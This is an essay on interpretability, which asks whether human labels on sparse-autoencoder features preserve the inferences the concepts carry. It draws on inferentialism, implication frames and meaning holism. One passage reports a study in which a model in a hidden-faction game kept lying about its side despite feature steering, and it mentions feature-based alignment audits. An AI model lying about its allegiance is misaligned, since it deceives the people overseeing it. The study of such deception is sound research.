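# Mapping Neural Network Features to Human Concepts While Preserving Inferential Structure

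## Features, labels and concepts

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. They search for parts of a network's internal activity that track something recognisable, and name those parts with ordinary words such as "cat", "Texas" or "deception". The meanings of these words are connected to those of other words, so anyone who knows that a thing is a cat also knows that it is an animal and not a dog. Even if the names are well chosen, the named parts of the network may not stand in matching relations to one another.

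### Activations and neurons

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies and adds them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a neuron as a single unit that takes in values from several other units and puts out one number, called its activation on that input. A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' activations. Many layers also apply a rule called ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero, so a neuron can be active (or "fire") on some inputs and silent on others.

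Anyone who holds the weights can record every activation on any input, but it is hard to find out what the numbers stand for. The obvious approach, studying neurons one at a time, works only some of the time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and takes most of its examples from an image classifier called InceptionV1. Some InceptionV1 neurons fire for curves at a particular angle, and one fires for dogs' heads whichever way the dog is facing. Another fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images built to activate this neuron as strongly as possible contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, which is evidence against the idea that it detects some subtle visual property shared by cats and cars.

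Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that, in several kinds of language model, even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently respond to others, although the typical strength of the response differs from concept to concept.

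Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

Some researchers question whether neurons that seem polysemantic really are. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, cite Nick Cammarata's argument that such neurons often detect one coherent pattern. They consider a neuron polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary, because the inputs that activate it always form a set, and people may lack a word for that set. This seems right, but it does not help a reader who wants a label in English.

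### Features as directions

Combinations of neurons may be the right unit if single neurons are not. A direction in activation space is a combination of a layer's neurons in fixed proportions. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when each feature has its own direction $W_i$ and the activation vector is a weighted sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present.

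Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, checked this idea by giving an image network a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of the two together. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the vector for the joint photograph. Across ten further examples, the summed vectors matched better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas summing the raw pixels did no better than the baseline (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, but the effect is surprising because the network applies many non-linear operations to the pixels to produce the vectors.

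Directions may also explain polysemantic neurons. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Given two dimensions and five features that were usually present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs, the network represented more of them by using directions that were not all at right angles. Each feature then interferes slightly with the others. This interference does little harm when two features rarely occur together, and ReLU can filter out small amounts of it. Representing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.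 A neuron that lies partly along several of these directions will fire for all of them. According to *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), there is now ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes, the simplest being features that are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a different example, in which four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If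 it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. For this reason, the group gave up trying to train networks with neurons that each have one meaning. The alternative is to decompose the activations of a network that has already been trained.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

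The usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network of its own, trained to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those values:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d .$$

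Here $f(x)$ is a list with one entry per SAE feature, usually far longer than $x$. Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training fits $W_d$, the matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A popular variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores on each input.

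Sparsity makes the decomposition possible. Infinitely many long lists of feature values can add up to the same short vector, and requiring few non-zero entries narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely and judged its typical feature much easier to interpret than a neuron.

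An SAE feature is whatever direction helps to reconstruct activations from a few active features. The training objective has no term for human concepts or for what the rest of the network does with a feature, so it is a real discovery that so many of these directions look like something a person would name. But if "cat" and "animal" both appear in the dictionary, training has not required them to be related as the words are. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a network is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

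### Labels, probes and interventions

Training an SAE yields numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher collects the inputs on which it is most active and looks for what they share. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe this as the main current practice. Researchers often use a language model to find what the inputs share, and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini. One feature described in that paper has three representative sentences, which all report how music critics received a song. Two of the reviews were favourable and one was mixed. The concept could be "music criticism", "reception of a song", or something to do with the stock phrases of encyclopedia articles about pop singles, because the three sentences fit all of these.

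The word "feature" is itself ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on interpretability, points out that researchers use it both for things inside the network and for things in the world. The philosopher proposes separating the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, such as fur. Using "feature" only for the vehicle and "concept" for what the label expresses keeps the two apart.

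Probing starts with a concept and looks for it in the network's activations. The researcher gathers inputs that fall under the concept and inputs that do not, records a layer's activations on both, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell them apart. If the classifier is linear, the direction perpendicular to its boundary can serve as the concept's direction in that layer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe for "four-legged" might do very well on a network whose output never depends on the number of legs.

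An intervention can test whether a network's output depends on a feature. The researcher changes an activation partway through the calculation to silence or amplify the feature, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the result with the unaltered output. Recording activations without changing them shows which features occur together, but not what depends on them.

### What a concept brings with it

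*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning, using the example of "cat". The extension is the collection of things that are cats. The meaning includes some inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and has four legs, a head and (usually) fur. People can label training images because they already know the meaning. The network receives only the labelled images, which are part of the extension.

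Philosophers call the full set of such relations the concept's inferential role. It covers what follows from applying the concept, what entitles someone to apply it, and what it rules out. For example, "it is a cat" implies "it is an animal", whiskers and a miaow entitle someone to say "it is a cat", and "it is a cat" rules out "it is a dog". These are material inferences, meaning that they are good because of what "cat", "animal" and "dog" mean, not because of their logical form. They also differ in strength. Being a cat guarantees being an animal, but the inference from "cat" to "four-legged" has exceptions, since a cat that has lost a leg is still a cat.

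Concepts with the same extension can differ in role, especially in a small collection. In a set of photographs that shows only healthy cats, dogs and cows, "animal" and "four-legged" apply to exactly the same pictures. Adding a sparrow, which is an animal without four legs, or a table, which has four legs but is not an animal, would distinguish them. Räz criticises current methods for identifying concepts through small sets of instances, which leave the meaning open. In one of Räz's examples, researchers found a neuron for "airplane" in a network that had learned to classify scenes. The network had apparently acquired it while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. The neuron may detect airplanes, but it might equally detect shiny tubes with horizontal bars, since both descriptions would fit the same regions of the same photographs. Räz still takes the fact that one internal concept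 serves several scene classes as evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts.

Much recent work on SAEs defines a concept by its extension, the set of examples it applies to, mainly because such sets are easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of data points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar definition but restores part of the concept's inferential role by requiring that whenever a specific feature such as "tennis racket" is active, the more general "tennis" feature is active too. This test is sensible but weaker than it may look, because two unrelated features can fire on the same inputs.

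### Cat, animal, four-legged

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on one layer of an image network and labels three features by the images that activate them most. The first feature's top images all show cats, so the researcher labels it "cat". The second's show horses, sparrows, cats and fish, so its label is "animal". The third's show dogs, cows and a few tables, so its label is "four-legged". Each label fits its top images, but that doesn't establish whether the network infers "animal" and "four-legged" from "cat".

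The top examples don't show whether the features preserve the inference from "cat" to "animal". The "animal" feature may not fire on many ordinary cats, in which case the inference fails. Another possibility is that all three features fire on every cat, but only because each responds to fur and paws independently, and turning up "cat" by hand doesn't affect whether later layers handle the input as an animal. A third possibility is that turning up "cat" does shift the later layers and the output towards what is true of animals. Only then would it be fair to say that the network uses "cat" as a reason for anything. The effect would have to appear downstream, because a standard SAE computes all its features in parallel from the same activation vector, and none of them feeds into another.

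Someone who reads "this feature means deception" will infer that the model is misleading someone when the feature is active, that it is honest when the feature is inactive, and that turning the feature down will make it more truthful. These inferences hold only if the feature plays the role in the network that its label implies. They matter in practice because Anthropic used SAE features, among other tools, to assess the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. They can also fail. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a model playing a game of hidden factions kept lying about which side it was on when researchers adjusted features with automatically generated labels related to deception.

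## What it means for a labelling to preserve inference

To check whether the inferences people would draw from features' labels hold for the features themselves, a researcher has to decide which relations between features should match the relations between concepts, and how exact the match should be. Mathematicians have standard terms for how exact a match is. Choosing the relations is harder, and philosophers of language have argued about it for decades.

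### Kinds of map

If $x \le y$ means "$x$ implies $y$", then the concepts "cat", "dog" and "animal" satisfy cat ≤ animal and dog ≤ animal, and neither converse holds. Suppose an SAE has three features, numbered 17, 42 and 58. For now, we say that feature $i$ implies feature $j$ if $j$ is active on every input that activates $i$. Suppose also that features 17 and 58 each imply feature 42, and that no other implications hold between the three.

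A labelling is one-to-one if no two features share a label, but a one-to-one labelling can still fail to preserve inference. Suppose features 17 and 58 each imply feature 42. If 17 is labelled "animal", 42 "cat" and 58 "dog", each feature has its own label, but a reader would wrongly conclude that all animals are cats and that all dogs are cats. The correct inference from "cat" to "animal" would also be missing, because feature 42 does not imply feature 17.

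A homomorphism is a map $f$ that preserves relations, so $f(x) \le f(y)$ whenever $x \le y$. It need not be one-to-one. If one feature fires for tabbies, another for Siamese cats and a third for all animals, the labels "cat", "cat" and "animal" keep the order and lose only the distinction between tabbies and Siamese cats. Labelling every feature in the dictionary "animal" also gives a homomorphism, because "animal" implies "animal", but the labels then no longer distinguish any of the features.

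The direction of the map also matters. Suppose the feature labelled "animal" does not activate on cats or dogs, so that no feature implies any other. The labelling then has no relations to preserve, so it counts as a homomorphism from features to concepts, even a one-to-one homomorphism. But someone reading the labels infers relations between features from relations between words, and here would be wrong every time. That reader needs a homomorphism from concepts to features.

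An embedding is a one-to-one map under which $x \le y$ holds exactly when $f(x) \le f(y)$ holds. Sending "cat" to feature 17, "dog" to 58 and "animal" to 42 is an embedding. It is also an isomorphism, because it covers all three of the SAE's features. If the SAE had a fourth feature, for a carpet texture without a name, the map would still be an embedding but not an isomorphism. When a dictionary has a hundred thousand features and the vocabulary is modest, an embedding is usually the most we can hope for.

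All of these terms are relative to a chosen relation. The embedding above preserves implication, but it might not preserve exclusion. Features 17 and 58 might still fire together on many images of a single animal, even though "cat" rules out "dog". A researcher who cares about exclusion has to check it separately.

### Four things "implies" can mean

So far, "feature A implies feature B" has meant that every input that activates A also activates B. It could also mean that B is likely to be active given that A is, that A's activity causes B's activity, or that when the network treats something as an A, its subsequent output is what would be right for a B.

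The imaginary cases below show that these claims can come apart.

| Case | Inclusion | Probability | Causation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" fires whenever "cat" fires, but the SAE computes the two side by side and the later layers use neither | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Four-legged" fires on 97 of every 100 inputs that activate "cat"; the SAE computes the two side by side, and the network describes cats as four-legged | no | yes | no | yes |
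| "Whiskers" in an early layer excites "cat" in a later one, but most whiskered animals in the data are dogs, and a "snout" feature cancels the effect | no | no | yes | no |
| A language model answers that cats are animals, while its "animal" feature stays silent on text about cats | no | no | no | yes |

Inclusion and probability are the simplest to measure, since both need only recorded activations, but they are easy to satisfy by accident. A feature that fires on 98% of inputs will be probable given almost anything, so a high conditional probability means little unless it is compared with how often the feature fires overall. A feature that never fires satisfies inclusion in every other feature, because no input can be a counterexample. Dictionaries do contain features that rarely or never fire, so a careless count of inclusions would include some of these empty cases.

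Testing causal claims requires interventions, and testing claims about output requires a way to judge what the network produces. A reader who uses "this feature means deception" to predict what the model will do is relying on both kinds of claim.

### Material inference

The claim about output is the closest of these to inferentialism, the philosophical view that a sentence's meaning consists primarily in which inferences to and from it are good. Wilfrid Sellars argued for the importance of material inferences in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom later built a general theory of language on them. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) proposes Brandom's theory as an account of meaning for language models as a whole. Testing labels requires much less than that. It doesn't even require networks to have minds, since Räz treats having a concept as an ability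 that doesn't require mental states or consciousness.

"It is a cat, so it has four legs" is a material inference with exceptions. Inferentialists accept it as good without a hidden premise, and also accept that further information can defeat it. A logician may instead want to treat it as shorthand for a valid argument with the hidden premise "all cats have four legs". Taken strictly, that premise implies that a cat that loses a leg is no longer a cat. Adding "unless it has lost a leg" does not cover a cat born with three, and there is no reason to expect the list of exceptions to end.

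Such inferences are common in expert work. Hlobil (2026), in *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics*, gives the example of a middle-aged man with chest pain that radiates to his left arm. He is probably having a heart attack, but that conclusion no longer follows if his ECG and cardiac enzymes are normal and the pain gets worse when he moves. Similarly, someone who signed a contract to pay must pay, unless they signed it under duress. Whether these inferences are good is a question for medicine and law. Hlobil wants a formal framework that can take them as given, and notes that mathematics is one of the few fields without inferences of this kind.

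Ulf Hlobil and Brandom set out such a framework in their book *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). Its basic object is an implication frame, which Brown (2026), in *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism*, defines as a set of sentences together with a list of good implications. An implication $\Gamma \vdash \Delta$ has a collection of premises $\Gamma$ and a collection of conclusions $\Delta$. It is good if accepting everything in $\Gamma$ while rejecting everything in $\Delta$ is out of bounds. When $\Delta$ is empty, this amounts to saying that nobody may accept all the premises together, so a frame covers what a concept rules out as well as what follows from it. The cat example looks like this:

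$$\text{cat} \vdash \text{four legs}$$
$$\text{cat},\ \text{lost a leg} \nvdash \text{four legs}$$
$$\text{cat},\ \text{lost a leg},\ \text{four legs} \vdash$$

The second line breaks monotonicity, the rule of ordinary logic that adding premises never makes a good inference bad. A frame may also break transitivity, so two good inferences don't always combine into a third. *Elenchus* (2026), a proposal for building knowledge bases through dialogue, reports that Hlobil and Brandom insist only that nobody may assert and deny the same sentence.

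Hlobil shows that anyone who accepts defeasible inferences and wants to keep classical logic and an ordinary "if" must give up transitivity. Suppose "it has four legs" follows from "it is a cat". In classical logic, a conditional follows from its "then" part, so "if it has lost a leg, it has four legs" follows from "it has four legs". Chaining these inferences gives an inference from "it is a cat" to the conditional. But a conditional follows from some premises exactly when its "then" part follows from those premises plus its "if" part. So "it is a cat" and "it has lost a leg" would together imply "it has four legs", which is false. Hlobil avoids this result by giving up unrestricted chaining.

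Brown describes a sentence's content as two roles, one as a premise and one as a conclusion. If every sentence implies itself and chaining always works, each role determines the other. Without chaining, they can vary separately. Something similar may be true of features. The inputs that activate a "cat" feature are evidence about "cat" as a conclusion, and the effects of turning the feature up are evidence about "cat" as a premise. A feature could fit its label well in one role and badly in the other, so researchers have to test both.

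A frame has too many candidate implications for anyone to test them all. Each sentence can appear on the left of an implication, on the right, on both sides or on neither, so $n$ sentences give $4^n$ candidates. Under Hlobil and Brandom's condition, those with a sentence on both sides are automatically good, which leaves $3^n$ to decide. That is 27 for the three sentences about the cat and about 3.5 billion for twenty labels, so any claim that a labelling preserves inferential role rests on a sample.

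### Sound interpretations

Preserving inference can be defined fairly exactly in terms of frames. Brown defines a morphism between frames as a map that sends every good implication to a good implication, which makes it a kind of homomorphism. A morphism is conservative if an implication is good in the first frame exactly when its image is good in the second. Hlobil and Brandom's sound interpretations meet the same two-way condition, but they can map a sentence to a combination of several contents. This is useful here because a network might use several features at once for "cat".

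To apply this to a network, we must first decide when an implication between features is good, using any of the four readings above. Suppose we choose probability, with a threshold of 0.9, and nearly all the cat photographs in the data were taken indoors. Then the feature "cat" implies "four-legged", as it should, but it also implies "indoors". The map from concepts to features might preserve every human inference about cats and still be unsound, because the features support an inference that the concepts do not. Checking only that the expected inferences hold will miss this kind of error.

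Soundness is relative to a vocabulary, and a small vocabulary can allow sound mappings between sentences with different meanings. For example, "it started in state S" supports "it is in state S now" unless "it has changed state" is true, and the three cannot all be true together. "Cat", "four legs" and "lost a leg" follow the same pattern, so mapping one set of sentences to the other is sound, although "cat" does not mean "started in state S". Hlobil's contract example has a slightly different pattern. A person who signed under duress might still owe the money for another reason, so "contract", "duress" and "must pay" can all be true together. This difference of one implication is enough to distinguish the contract example from the cat example.

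### Why inclusion cannot capture "four legs"

Write $E(A)$ for the set of inputs on which feature A is active, and suppose $E(A)$ lies inside $E(B)$. For any third feature C,

$$E(A) \cap E(C) \subseteq E(A) \subseteq E(B).$$

If feature B is active on every input that activates feature A, then B is also active whenever A and any other feature C are both active. Exact inclusion is therefore monotonic, meaning that no extra premise can defeat the inference from A to B. For example, if "four-legged" is active on every input that activates "cat", it is wrongly active on three-legged cats. If it is correctly inactive on them, the inclusion fails, and by a strict test the network has not learned the inference.

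The hierarchy test that Grandien and colleagues used requires the general feature to fire whenever the specific one does. It therefore suits "cat" and "animal" but not "cat" and "four-legged", and much of what people know about cats is more like the second pair.

Conditional probability can represent the exception. Suppose "cat" fires on 1,000 images and "four-legged" fires on 970 of them, but not on the 30 that show a cat with a missing leg. The probability of "four-legged" is 0.97 given "cat" and 0 given "cat" and "lost a leg". Conditional probability can also represent inferences that fail to chain. Penguins are birds and most birds fly, but the probability of flying given "penguin" is close to zero.

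But an overall score of 0.97 doesn't show whether a network has learned a rule with exceptions or has learned a strict rule badly. Imagine another network in which "four-legged" fires on all 30 cats with a missing leg and misses 30 healthy cats at random. It also scores 0.97, but its exceptions are the wrong cats. To tell these networks apart, a researcher has to collect images of cats with a missing leg and measure the probability again on those.

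### Whether probability is enough

If conditional probability does so well, why use implication frames? Probability theory has simple rules and allows for degrees of belief, whereas an implication in a frame is either good or bad. Probability theory can also take account of material relations. For example, the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities, and "Bob is married" and "Bob is a bachelor" are mutually exclusive because of what the words mean.

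Inferentialists reply that probability theory is a formal calculus that works the same way whatever its sentences are about. Someone has to understand "cat" and "four legs" before assigning a probability to one given the other, so the probability cannot explain what gives the words their meaning. Inferentialists do not deny that probabilities reflect meanings. Replacing "four legs" with "two legs" sharply lowers the probability given "cat", but this does not show that probabilities give the words their meaning.

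Inferentialists also object that probability imposes structure of its own. Suppose that, given "cat", both "fur" and "four legs" have probability 0.97. Then 3% of cats lack four legs and 97% have fur, so at most 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1%, of furry cats lack four legs. In general, if two conclusions are each highly probable given the premises, adding one to the premises can do little to defeat the other. Hlobil and Brandom's framework allows concepts that don't obey even this rule.

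The last objection matters little for testing features, because activation counts are frequencies and will obey the rule anyway. A better reason to keep probability and inference apart is that frequencies do not distinguish what belongs to a concept from what happens to go with it. In the indoor photographs, "indoors" might be as probable given "cat" as "four-legged" is. Frequencies also shift with the data. In a collection from a veterinary surgeon who specialises in amputations, "four-legged" would have a low probability given "cat", but the meaning of "cat" would be the same. Probability is a good way to measure what the features do, but we need another source for the list of inferences they ought to support.

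### Sound translation in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have offered their own definitions. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a user if translating and inferring can happen in either order. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own inference and $\tau$ the translation from the model's variables into the user's. The requirement is

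$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, the inputs are pictures of the digits 0 and 1. We can run the model on its two input variables, get the output 1, and translate that as "even". Or we can translate the inputs first, as "not a one" and "not red", and work out by arithmetic that the number must be even. If both routes give the same answer on every input, the model's steps match the user's. Checking every input is impractical for raw data, since even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible states, about $10^{30}$. Barbiero and colleagues therefore check a small set of concepts, since ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.

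Agreement between the routes doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. In another of their examples, the model has Latin labels, "unum" for one and "nulla" for zero, but the variable labelled "unum" is active for zeros and the variable labelled "nulla" is active for ones. If a translation sends "unum" to "zero" and "nulla" to "one", the arithmetic is correct and the routes agree, but anyone who knows Latin will still misread the variables.

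They also require the translation itself to be sound. They define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects, where the sentences are all those true of every one of the objects and the objects are all those that satisfy every one of the sentences. A translation is sound if the translated sentences still fit the same objects in this way. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same things, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not.

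This demand is stricter than Hlobil and Brandom's in one way, because it ties the words to particular objects. "Cat" could not be mistaken for "started in state S" if the two applied to different things. But it is weaker in another way, because one sentence implies another in this scheme if every object that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. That is inclusion again, so the scheme cannot represent an inference that "lost a leg" can defeat.

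Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from changes instead of sets. If a person judges that a transformation makes an apple larger, the model's score for "size" must also go up. Only the direction matters, because units of size are arbitrary. In practice, a researcher can use pairs of images. If people judge one object to be rounder than the other, the model's score for "round" should be higher for that object.

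This requirement fits graded features well, and it would rule out a "size" label on a feature that tracks smallness. But it applies to each concept separately, so it doesn't constrain how concepts relate to one another. Suppose a model's scores for "cat" and "animal" match a person's scores perfectly, and a blurry photograph of a cat gets 0.6 for "cat" and 0.7 for "animal". If the "cat" feature counts as active above 0.5 and the "animal" feature above 0.8, only the "cat" feature is active. The inference from "cat" to "animal" then fails, even though both labels meet the requirement.

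The same work also requires the output to stay the same under any change to the input that leaves all the shared concepts unchanged. Turning an apple upside down does not make it less round, so it should not stop the model from recognising an apple. This requirement prevents the model from relying on anything the user has no word for, but it doesn't ensure that the model relies on the concepts in the right way. For example, a model that answered "not an animal" whenever its "cat" score was high could satisfy it.

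### People's own inferences

All these definitions compare the network with a human standard, such as the function $h$ or a list of good implications, but people's class inclusions don't form a tidy hierarchy. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, Hampton (1982) asked twenty students whether various objects were chairs, beds, lamps, shelves or cases, whether those categories were furniture, and whether the objects themselves were furniture. Half of the students agreed that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture.

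Of the judgements made by students who counted the intermediate kind as furniture, 22% followed this pattern. In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight broader categories including plants, tools and sports, the figure was 21.2%. Fifteen of those students consistently counted clocks as furniture, and fourteen of the fifteen accepted that Big Ben is a clock but denied that it is furniture. Hampton picked the objects to produce this pattern and expected it in about a quarter of cases, so these percentages do not show how common it is in daily life.

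Ambiguity cannot explain all the cases, although a car's headlight may be a "lamp" in a different sense from the lamp on a table. Hampton tested this explanation on the 44 objects that had divided the students most evenly. If the word were ambiguous, students who avoided the inconsistency should have kept to one sense and denied both that the object was a lamp and that it was furniture. But students denied both in only about half of the consistent answers, and accepted both in the rest.

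Hampton's explanation is that people hear "a chair is furniture" as "typically, a chair is furniture". A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it, whereas a chair resembles furniture because it has legs and stands in a home. The students in the second experiment were no less confident about the general statements after judging the awkward objects. Hampton thought most of them would say no if asked outright whether *all* chairs are furniture. *Thinking Intuitively*, a later review, notes that reasoning strictly about classes is remarkably hard for people and takes training.

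A researcher therefore has to choose between the classes in a reference taxonomy and the judgements people make. The choice can affect whether a feature passes. If a network's "furniture" feature fires on most chairs but not on car seats, it matches the judgements of half of Hampton's students, but it would fail a strict inclusion test.

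## How much of the structure two systems must share

Hampton's students disagreed about whether a car seat is furniture, but it would be odd to conclude that they had different concepts of furniture. A network and a person will disagree about much more. If a feature labelled "cat" supports most but not all of the inferences people make about cats, is the label nearly right or wrong? Philosophers have long argued about the same question for pairs of people, and one well-known argument implies that even a small difference makes the label wrong.

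### The argument from holism

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, so that a change in one changes all the rest. The first three steps below give the usual argument for it, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore set out in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*. The last two steps extend the argument to networks.

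1. A concept's inferential relations are at least part of what makes it the concept it is.
2. No principled line separates the relations that matter from those that don't.
3. So all of a concept's inferential relations matter.
4. No two systems share all their inferential relations.
5. So no two systems share a concept, and no human label is right for any feature of a network.

The conclusion applies to people too. Fodor and Lepore point out that a holist seems forced to accept that no two people ever share a belief and that nobody ever changes their mind. Someone who stops thinking that dogs make good pets would now mean something different by "dog", and so wouldn't be rejecting what they used to believe. Few philosophers accept these consequences outright, so most look for a step in the argument to reject.

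The move from step 2 to step 3 is shaky because, as Fodor and Lepore note, it is a slippery slope argument. No exact number of hairs separates bald heads from the rest, but it doesn't follow that every head is bald. Still, anyone who thinks only some relations matter will want to know which ones.

Atomists avoid the question by rejecting step 1. They hold that "dog" means dog because of some connection between the word and dogs, for example that dogs cause people to say it. A language could then have a word for dogs and no other words. Researchers do much the same as atomists when they name a feature after the inputs that activate it most. This protects the label "cat" from holism, but it also removes any reason to expect the "animal" feature to fire on cats. Atomists also have trouble explaining mistakes, a problem that *Meaning Holism* (2014), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,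 describes as unsolved. If a "cat" feature also fires on a few foxes, an atomist has to explain why those are errors rather than evidence that the feature means "cat or fox".

### Counting only some relations

Molecularists keep step 1 and reject step 2. They tie a word's meaning to a small set of inferences that people with very different beliefs can share. Ned Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of a molecularist who says that "chase" means "try to catch". Two people could then share the concept of chasing even if they disagreed about everything else to do with it.

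The natural way to pick out the inferences that two systems must share is by the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts "pediatricians are doctors", which seems true just because of what the words mean, with "pediatricians are rich", which depends on how much pediatricians earn. If this distinction is sound, a "cat" feature must support the inference to "animal" but need not support the inference to "indoors", no matter how many of the photographs show cats indoors.

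The distinction is hard to explain without assuming it. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, proposed replacing words with their definitions. "Pediatricians are doctors" then becomes "doctors who specialise in children are doctors", which is true by logic alone. But the replacement is legitimate only if the two expressions mean the same, and sameness of meaning is what needed explaining. W. V. O. Quine argued in the 1950s that philosophers had no adequate account of it. Fodor and Lepore find the same circularity in molecularism, which explains a word's meaning as its role in analytic inferences, because analytic inferences are those that meaning guarantees.

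Their example is a person who believes that brown cows are dangerous. From "it is a brown cow" this person infers "it is brown", "it is an animal" and "it is dangerous". Of these inferences, the structure of the phrase guarantees only "it is brown", because "brown" is one of its parts. Quine's doubts apply to any attempt to show that "animal" belongs to the meaning of "cow" while "dangerous" is only a belief about some cows.

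Philosophers have grown more optimistic about the distinction in recent decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although it remains controversial. Testing labels may not require it. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami has argued that only some of a person's beliefs matter in a given conversation. When someone offers sugar with coffee, it matters that both people think sugar is sweet, but their beliefs about sugar cane don't matter. In the same way, a researcher who wants to use a "deception" feature as a warning can list the inferences that this use relies on and test those. The purpose determines which inferences to list, so the researcher doesn't need a theory of meaning. However, a label can be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

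### Similarity and the problem of dimensions

Many holists accept that no two systems share all their inferential relations, but deny that they have to. On this view the step from 4 to 5 fails, because similar concepts are enough. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) gives the example of John, who believes that mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan, who believes that they grow from spores. We want to say that John knows less about mushrooms than Joan, which makes sense only if their concepts correspond.

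Similarity between concepts is harder to explain than it looks. Suppose two people's concepts of George Washington are similar because they share many beliefs about him. Fodor asked whether they literally share those beliefs. If they do, some of their concepts are identical, so the explanation still depends on identity. If their beliefs are only similar, that similarity also needs to be explained.

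Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, tried to explain similarity without counting beliefs. In his state-space account, a representation is a point or region in a many-dimensional space, and representations are similar if they lie close together. A space for faces might have one dimension for nose width and others for other visible properties. Churchland thought the space people use for faces probably has at least twenty dimensions.

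Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that "close together" makes sense only within a single space. To compare two people's concepts, we would first have to establish that their spaces have the same dimensions, and deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the original problem again. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) gives the example of two people who think alike about Nebraska, except that one has a view about how far it is from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and Churchland's account doesn't explain how to measure similarity between the two spaces.

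The same problem arises for networks. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even if they have the same number, there is no reason to think neuron 12 in one does the same job as neuron 12 in the other.

### Comparing distances instead

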